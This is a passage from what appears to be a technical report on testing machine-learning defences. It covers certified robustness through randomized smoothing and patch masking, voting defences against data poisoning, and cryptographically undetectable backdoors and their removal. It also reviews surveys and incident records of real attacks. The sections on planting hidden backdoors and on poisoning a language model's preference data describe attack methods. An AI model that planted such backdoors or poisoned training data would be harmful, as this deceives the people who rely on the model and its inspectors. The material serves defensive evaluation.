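3. Bound the winner's probability. The votes are only a sample, so compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the true probability of the winning label, and an upper bound $\overline{p_B}$ on that of any other label.
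4. Compute the radius within which the answer cannot change:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to bound its probability with 99.9% confidence. They set $\overline{p_B} = 1-\underline{p_A}$, which reduces the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

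Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and the classifier labels 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "stop sign". The lower bound is then about 0.900, $\Phi^{-1}(0.900)$ is 1.28, and $R$ is 0.32. No change with an $L_2$ size below 0.32 can alter the answer. Such changes include moving one pixel value by 81 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or a hundred values by 8 steps each.

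The proof works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the vote share after a change $\delta$ falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of size 0.2 could lower the share of "stop sign" from 90% to no less than 68%, so the output would still be "stop sign". The share could fall to 50% only if the change reached 0.32. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, and proving a larger radius would require more information about it.

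On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report these results for the best choice of noise at each radius:

| $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within that radius would alter the label. Adding more noise allows proofs at larger radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy on unattacked images falls. The figures come from 500 images, so the 49% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

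These radii are small compared with the budgets in most attack tests. The usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8 allows an attack to change every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 steps, which is an $L_2$ change of about 12.

### The cost of smoothing

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, as *RRISE* (2026) points out. Adding more copies also brings diminishing returns. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the formula gives a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$.

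The smoothed classifier is much faster when it doesn't compute a certificate. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, which is still too slow for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. The classifier also abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of clean images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force an abstention with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, so a scenario needs to specify what the system does when it gets no answer.

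Recent work reduces the computation needed for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast with higher certified accuracy. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and calibrates it once, so that the predicted radii hold with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes that need less computation, but their guarantees are "marginal", meaning they hold on average over inputs. A marginal guarantee is weaker than a proof for each image, because an attacker may be able to choose the inputs on which it fails.

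The classifier also has to classify noisy images accurately. For one earlier form of smoothing on CIFAR-10, the Laplace paper lists a certified accuracy of 69.8% at an $L_1$ radius of 0.5 when training included noisy images. Without noisy images in training, it was 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

### Masking out a patch

A typical sticker changes an image by far more than the radii that smoothing certified on ImageNet. If a patch covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image and changes each value by half the brightness range, the change has an $L_2$ size of about 27. Certified patch defences instead assume a limit on the patch's area and let the attacker put anything inside it.

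Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover parts of the image with masks. They choose the masks so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. The defence then works in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn. If all these two-mask images keep the minority label, return it. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

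To certify a clean test image, the tester applies every possible pair of masks and checks that the classifier is right each time. Suppose it is, and an attacker then adds a patch. The mask that hides the patch leaves an image identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly and still does so under every second mask. If a mask leaves part of the patch visible, the classifier may give a wrong label, but adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct one, so the wrong label fails the second round. The argument holds even if the attacker knows the model and the defence completely.

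On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Earlier certified patch defences had reached a clean accuracy of only about 55%.

Road signs are harder, because the part that distinguishes one from another is small and central. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German signs, with 36 masks and a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A mask over the digits makes a 30 sign look like an 80 sign. With one normally trained network, the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit test signs. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the same masks. The table gives percentage accuracy for their larger network, ResNet-50.

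| Training | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Certified | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| With masks | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With normal training, a defence that comes with a proof made the model slightly less accurate under an actual attack. The proof was correct but applied to almost none of the images. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once and tested 2,000 images, but the rise from 4.8% to 60.0% is far too large to be due to chance.

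Certification needs 666 runs of the classifier per image, one for each pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. In use, the defence needs 36 runs if the first-round predictions agree and up to 666 if they do not. If each run took a millisecond, a clean sign would take 36 milliseconds and an attacked one up to two thirds of a second. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification, making it proportional to the number of masks instead of the number of pairs.

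Xiang and colleagues can certify only labelled test images, because the check requires the correct label. The 62.1% is therefore an estimate of how often the defence will hold, and a driver has no guarantee that it will hold for the sign ahead. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence to provide certified recovery after deployment, for images that already contain a patch.

### Voting against poisoned data

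*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies a similar idea to training data. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of $k$ groups based on the example's own content. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every new input. Inserting or deleting one example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose that 50 models vote on a picture of a stop sign. "Stop" gets 30 votes, "speed limit" gets 12, and other labels share the remaining 8. Each poisoned example can at most move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. The number of poisoned examples that the answer is certain to withstand is

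$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{stop}} - (n_{\text{speed}} + t)}{2} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{30-(12+1)}{2} \right\rfloor = 8.$$

Here $t$ is 1 if "speed limit" wins ties and 0 if "stop" does, and the brackets mean rounding down. After eight poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 22 to 20 for "stop". A ninth could make it 21 to 21, and "speed limit" would win the tie. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, the guarantee covers only four alterations, because each counts as one deletion and one insertion and may affect two groups.

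According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not work on a model trained without poisoned data.

The table shows the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The last column is Levine and Feizi's training time per model multiplied by the number of models, although a developer could train many of them at once.

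| Data | Models | Changes withstood | Clean accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 2.4 hours |
| German road signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 2.2 hours |
| German road signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 2.7 hours |

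Using more models raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, dividing the data among 250 models gives each about 200 images, which makes them too inaccurate to win votes by a wide margin. Even the best CIFAR-10 result lowers clean accuracy from about 95% with ordinary training to 70%. It covers 9 poisoned images, while the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues uses 500.

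If the defender can trust the images but not their labels, each model can learn from all the images and use only its own group's labels. This version withstood 176 wrong labels on the road signs, with a clean accuracy of 95.8%.

Part of the weakness may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when its models need as few training examples as possible. Progress would then depend mainly on finding models that need less data.

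The guarantee also assumes that one poisoned example can control a whole model, which is usually too pessimistic. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends these certificates to models that write text and compares them with an actual attack. The attack manipulated 10% of the data used to train a small language model on human preferences. At the lower of two randomness settings, it succeeded 35.7% of the time for one target topic against a single model, and 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20 models. The attack came from earlier work, so one designed to defeat the vote might succeed more often.

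### Attacks outside the budget

A certificate covers only attacks within its assumed budget. PatchCleanser's proof applies to a printed sticker as well as a digital one, because the sticker's ink and lighting don't matter if a single mask covers it. But a second sticker elsewhere on the sign requires a different set of masks, and the proof doesn't cover a projector that changes the colour of the whole sign. Xiang and colleagues also analyse attacks with two patches and patches of other shapes, but the defender still has to estimate the patch's size in advance.

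Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness only to changes inside a ball around the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other shapes, which would allow larger changes in some directions than in others, but no simple bound describes how mud, shadows or a bent sign change an image.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that models in safety-critical uses should, at a minimum, be certified against small changes to their inputs. This is reasonable, since if a barely visible change can fool a model, the model is unlikely to be safe against a determined attacker.

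Certificates also cover simpler tasks than a working system performs. The image results above are for classifiers, not the detectors and trackers that a car needs. *CertMask* leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing itself has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor in the model and can then use a secret key to get any rejected application approved by changing it slightly. The paper proves that, in certain cases, no efficient inspection can distinguish this model from one without a backdoor, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

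The result depends on the type of model, the inspector's access and an assumption about which mathematical problems are hard:

| Model | What the inspector has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Query access | One-way functions exist: functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| One hidden layer of random cosine features | All parameters and training data | Certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case |
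| One hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | All parameters and training data | Sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables, is hard; this rests on the average-case hardness of finding a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network |

Nobody has proved these assumptions, but one-way functions are basic to cryptography, and lattice problems underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

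The first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each loan application, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a possible signature for the rest. A valid signature activates the backdoor. An inspector who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to trigger it, but one who can read the model's parameters might notice the signature check, because this construction does not hide it.

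In the other two constructions, the company uses the agreed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. Checking the data and the training program would not reveal the tampering. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them, but such proofs require much more computation than the training itself.

Neither construction covers an ordinary deep network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that both need a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model doesn't have. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key to the cosine construction can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so the backdoor is hidden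 but gives its owner no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deep networks. The first layer must be random, fixed during training and much narrower than the input. The later layers must not greatly enlarge or shrink the differences between the values they receive, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoored and honestly trained models are so similar statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which is which. The key lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently.

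An attacker who can only poison the data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that if ordinary training can learn the backdoor's behaviour from a given number of labelled samples, a defender with that many such samples can learn it too. The proof covers reconstructing the backdoor but not detecting or removing it. The high detection scores in TrojAI do not contradict the 2022 result, because TrojAI's testers did not use cryptographic constructions.

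### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses hand-washing, which removes germs you cannot see, as an analogy for methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Suppose that $n = 100$ and a user who wants $7+5$ suspects that the program is wrong for exactly that sum. The user picks a random number, such as 38, and asks for $7+38$ and $5-38$. The answers are 45 and 67, which add up to 12 modulo 100, so the user gets the sum without ever asking the program for $7+5$. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

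When the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, the method picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, chosen so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on most inputs will probably be accurate at both points, so the user can extrapolate from its two answers to the input of interest. Repeating this and taking the median removes occasional bad values. The method needs no new labelled data, but it magnifies errors. For a model that predicts prices from 100 input variables, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within $1,000 of the true price only if the suspect model is accurate to within 50 cents on most inputs.

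Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also cover polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. In each case, the defender must assume that the correct answers follow a function of that type. A dishonest trainer cannot violate this assumption, because it is about the world and not the model, but nothing suggests that road-sign recognition satisfies it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves a further limit under a different definition, in which the trigger is random. When computing power is limited, defence is easier than learning the task from scratch, but it is impossible for kinds of model complex enough for their workings to be hidden.

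Randomised smoothing gives a certificate that holds even for a malicious model, so a trigger smaller than the certified radius cannot change the smoothed answer. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. The trainer can also corrupt the model's answers around a chosen input, such as a particular person's loan application. The smoothed classifier then gives the same wrong answer for all nearby inputs, with a valid certificate that the answer is stable.

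### Reporting a certified figure beside an attacked one

Saxena and colleagues' results show how a scenario could present both kinds of evidence. For the network trained with masks, the entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Budget | One square patch, 2.4% of the image, anywhere, any content |
| Clean accuracy with the defence | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy (lower limit) | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under attack (upper limit) | 85.7% |
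| Attack used | 100 steps against the undefended model, at a random position |
| Images | 2,000, the same for every figure |
| Cost in use | 36 to 666 runs of the classifier per image |

The proof and the test leave a gap of almost 26 points between the lower and upper limits. An attack adapted to the defence would probably reduce the upper limit, and a less conservative proof might raise the lower one.

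A certified accuracy does not belong in DARPA's DFOM formula. With the normally trained, undefended network as the baseline, the defence's accuracy under attack gives a DFOM of $(85.7-76.6)/(99.2-76.6)$, or 0.40. Substituting the certified 60.0% gives −0.73, as if the defence were harmful. The comparison is unfair because the 60.0% holds against every patch within the budget, while the undefended network's 76.6% is its accuracy against one fairly weak attack, and a stronger attack could reduce it much further.

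Reporting both figures also helps catch mistakes. If accuracy under attack falls below certified accuracy on the same images with the same budget, by more than the small error that smoothing allows, there is a mistake in the proof, the code or the test. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) made this comparison for a system that detects network attacks. Accuracy under attack was higher in every case, by up to 30 points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious bound based on only 200 noisy copies, but it used transfer attacks, whose weakness may explain part of the gap. The budgets also differed, because the attack had an $L_\infty$ limit and the certificate had an $L_2$ radius of the same numerical value. A scenario should use the same norm for both.

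## Surveys and incident reports from working systems

Every test or proof starts from an attacker the tester has imagined. Surveys of practitioners and incident records can show whether organisations meet such attackers in practice. This evidence is limited, but most of it describes attacks that are simpler and need fewer resources than those in research papers.

### What practitioners have encountered

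Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations for an early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. The staff feared poisoning attacks most, and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The answers reflect people's worries and don't show which attacks they had experienced.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners through an anonymous online questionnaire. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) had seen someone circumvent an AI system or workflow. When asked for details, only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems (such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency), and nine gave answers too vague to classify.

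Even the five reported cases are doubtful. Two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure anyone had caused them deliberately. Another involved job seekers who spammed a recruitment system. The remaining two were poisoning, and respondents described only one in any detail. In that case, a partner company's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work.

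The count of five may also be too low. In answer to a different question, one respondent described users who tested which comments triggered a spam filter, then shared what they learned. The count excludes this case, although it is a black-box evasion attack carried out by hand.

Respondents who considered poisoning or evasion irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach the data. Others doubted that anyone would have a motive. The ratings of how much each attack mattered are weaker evidence, because some respondents rated as a serious concern an attack that Grosse and colleagues had invented as a check. The invented attack did score lower than the real ones.

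### The access that papers assume

A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. They answered between April and July 2023 and worked in areas including healthcare (15.5%), cybersecurity (13.7%) and the car industry (9.2%). The rows of the table do not add up to 100% because some people did not answer.

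| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

An outsider could carry out a white-box evasion attack on 4.1% of the systems and a black-box one on 34.6%. White-box tests therefore simulate an attack that outsiders can rarely carry out, though this may not be true of employees.

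Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

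They conclude that research concentrates on the middle of the range, where few real systems are. This mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more. Such an attack would be possible on about 24% of the systems (the sum of the last three rows), and one that needs fewer than 100 queries could be possible on up to 44%. Attacks that need fewer queries therefore have more potential targets, but existing attacks already have many.

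For poisoning, the gap between research and practice is harder to measure. Thirteen of 16 poisoning papers assumed that the attacker alters between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. When survey respondents reported how much of their training data came from public sources, 10% to 30% was the least common answer. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and about 20% used some but less than a tenth. The public share of a company's training data is an upper limit on what an attacker could change, since nobody controls all the public data that a company collects. However, an attack may need only a tiny share of the data, as the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed.

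An attacker can also poison a model before the victim obtains it. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by someone else, so TrojAI's inspections of finished models address a common situation.

Other answers suggest scenarios that Armory lacks. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of at most 1,000 values, fewer than in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and 35.8% needed results in real time. A benchmark for these users would include small tables of data as well as images, and would limit how long a defence may take.

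Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 6% for their survey, but this assumes a random sample, and they recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. Three quarters of the respondents' companies had headquarters in North America or Europe. The survey also left out people who only used tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about today's chatbots and agents.

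### Cheap ways past a model

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate well-known brands to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks that had been around for decades.

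MITRE, the organisation behind APRICOT, also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One ATLAS record, reproduced on the website PromptRiskDB, appears to describe the same sample of 100 pages. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 cases), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages must have used more than one. The pages evaded the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the system caught them.

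The sample probably under-represents sophisticated attacks because it contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. An optimised attack might make the detector confidently wrong, and the experts would never see that page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their title's claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detection systems, but relies on their work instead of a new search for incidents.

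Attackers can also keep harmful content from reaching the model. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* analyses 1,551 malicious messages that passed every filter at five companies over ten months, until recipients reported them. To study the messages, the researchers had to build a tool that could get past pages designed to detect and block automated visitors. A more robust image classifier would not help if such a page blocks the scanner, because the classifier would never receive the image.

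Working systems also present more obstacles than a single model. Facebook's spam filter has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that use many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is mainly used. An attacker has to get past every layer and doesn't immediately learn the filter's decision. Similarly, most of the published sign attacks failed in tests on complete commercial cars.

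An attack takes skill and time as well as queries, so the number of queries alone can be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

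Gradient-based tests are still useful. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could replace the gradient with random changes and keep whichever worked best. A gradient finds a weakness faster, but a patient attacker could find the same weakness by trial and error. The field evidence supports adding simple attacks to a test more than it supports removing strong ones.

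### Crimes, influence operations and demonstrations

MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies in September 2025. MITRE also began labelling each technique by the strength of evidence for its use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. These labels are useful because the case studies include both crimes and exercises.

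The best-documented crime was an attack on face recognition. Starting in 2018, two people in China broke into a local tax system, set up a shell company and collected $77 million through false invoices, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* reports that they used a virtual camera app to feed a generated video to the face check, which accepted it as the victim.

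In this case, which AVID files under "adversarial example", the criminals replaced the whole camera feed with a convincing fake and did not need to optimise a change to an image. A patch-size or $L_\infty$ budget would exclude this attack, so a defence could do well in all of Armory's image scenarios and still fail against it.

Security teams have since shown that similar methods still work. In *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, Mitchell (2025) describes how staff at iProov, a biometrics company, used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass identity checks in a test environment. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes another exercise, in which MITRE's own team deceived a commercial face identification service with a physical attack that also involved ordinary hacking steps, such as finding valid accounts.

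Evidence of real data poisoning is weaker. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) presents four cases as prominent real-world examples, but two of them are research studies. One, from 2023, showed how an attacker could manipulate Wikipedia and LAION, a large image collection. The other, from 2018, altered the data behind a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

The other two cases involve real attackers. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay rapidly changed its behaviour by talking to it. More recently, the Russian-linked Pravda network has placed manipulated content in public sources from which developers may collect training data, including several language editions of Wikipedia. This is evidence of an attempt to shape public information, but it does not by itself show that the content changed a model.

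| Case | Attacker | Type | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-system face check | Criminals | Evasion | Real fraud with a reported loss |
| Phishing pages | Criminals | Evasion | Real pages; one component failed |
| Tay | Users | Poisoning | Real and publicly visible |
| Pravda network | Linked to a state | Poisoning | Real content; effect on models uncertain |
| Sabotaged labels | Partner's employees | Poisoning | One anonymous survey answer |
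| iProov's identity checks | Company's test team | Evasion | Success in a test environment |
| Face identification service | MITRE's test team | Evasion | Exercise on a commercial service |
| Wikipedia and LAION; warfarin | Researchers | Poisoning | Research only |

Incident counts depend heavily on the definition used. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports 254 attacks from the AI Incident Database, where Apruzzese and colleagues found no adversarial examples. The figure of 254 comes from a program that searched the reports for words such as "attack", which could also match reports of fraud or violence. Neither figure measures how often attackers defeat models.

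*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes more than 20 new case studies and wider coverage of language models and agents. ATLAS's growth partly reflects easier submission and more contributors, so it does not measure how fast attacks are increasing.

### Small risk or poor observation

One explanation for the shortage of known cases is that the risk is small. Most practitioners give outsiders no access to their models or training data, and criminals have easier options. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the low share of vulnerable systems in their 2023 survey may partly explain why few incidents are known.

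The other explanation is that few attacks are noticed or reported. A successful evasion attack looks like an ordinary mistake, and the practitioners who reported the vehicle errors could not tell whether they had seen an attack or a mistake. The 2023 survey included a question about how easy attacks would be to detect, but the answers were too uninformative to use. Companies have reasons not to disclose incidents, and the AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports. One person declined to take part in the 2022 survey because of confidentiality.

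Self-selection can bias the figures in either direction. Nine other people declined the 2022 survey because they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their work, and their absence would make attacks look more common than they are. Grosse and colleagues also recruited from an online community for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose members are unusually likely to know about such attacks.

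The short history of machine learning in production also limits what the records can show. In 2022, only 5.7% of respondents worked at organisations that had used machine-learning models in production for more than five years. Attackers had few valuable targets for much of the period the records cover.

A simple calculation shows how much observation matters. Suppose an investigator checks $n$ organisations chosen at random and finds no attacks, and that each attacked organisation has a probability $d$ of discovering and disclosing the attack. The highest attack rate consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

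$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{nd}.$$

If 300 organisations report no attacks and every attacked organisation would disclose, the upper limit on the share attacked is 1%. If only 2% of attacked organisations would disclose, the limit is 50%. Nobody knows the real disclosure rate, $d$, so a lack of reports alone cannot show that attacks are rare.

The better explanation depends on the attack. For white-box evasion by outsiders, the small-risk explanation has independent support, because few outsiders can obtain the model. Attackers have much easier access to public data and third-party models, and poisoning through them is difficult to detect, so the absence of known cases is less reassuring. Surveys of companies provide almost no evidence about attacks on military systems, GARD's main concern.

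Attackers may also change their methods. Criminals who can get past a detector by blurring a logo have no reason to try anything harder, but they may once developers fix that weakness. AI agents could also make the harder methods easier to carry out.

### Setting the weights of scenarios

Field evidence can help a tester decide how much each scenario should count. One method weights scenario $i$ by the expected number of attacks, $f_i$, multiplied by the harm from each success, $h_i$:

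$$w_i = \frac{f_i h_i}{\sum_j f_j h_j}$$

Suppose the operator of a phishing filter makes these estimates for one year:

| Scenario | Attacks | Harm per success | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to logos | 10,000 | $100 | 80% |
| Repeated queries to find a weakness | 100 | $500 | 4% |
| Attack by an insider with the model | 1 | $200,000 | 16% |

The operator multiplies each defence's attack success rate by these weights to compare expected losses. Weights based only on the number of attacks would give the insider scenario about 0.01% and effectively remove it from the test.

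The operator can estimate the first row from its own logs, but has little evidence for the last, insider attacks. If there were between 0.1 and 10 insider attacks a year, the weight of that scenario would range from 2% to 66%. The tester should calculate the ranking at both ends of the range. If the top-ranked defence changes, the operator needs better evidence about insiders or a defence that performs acceptably in both cases.

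ATLAS's labels can guide these estimates, but they do not measure how often a technique is used. A single incident is enough to make a technique "realized", and a "feasible" technique may be in use without anyone knowing. A tester could start with the "realized" techniques, estimate their frequency from logs, and give the others a wide range instead of a weight of zero. Industry averages are less useful to an operator that knows its own system. For example, the survey's 4.1% for white-box access is irrelevant to a company that has published its model, since every attacker can download the model.
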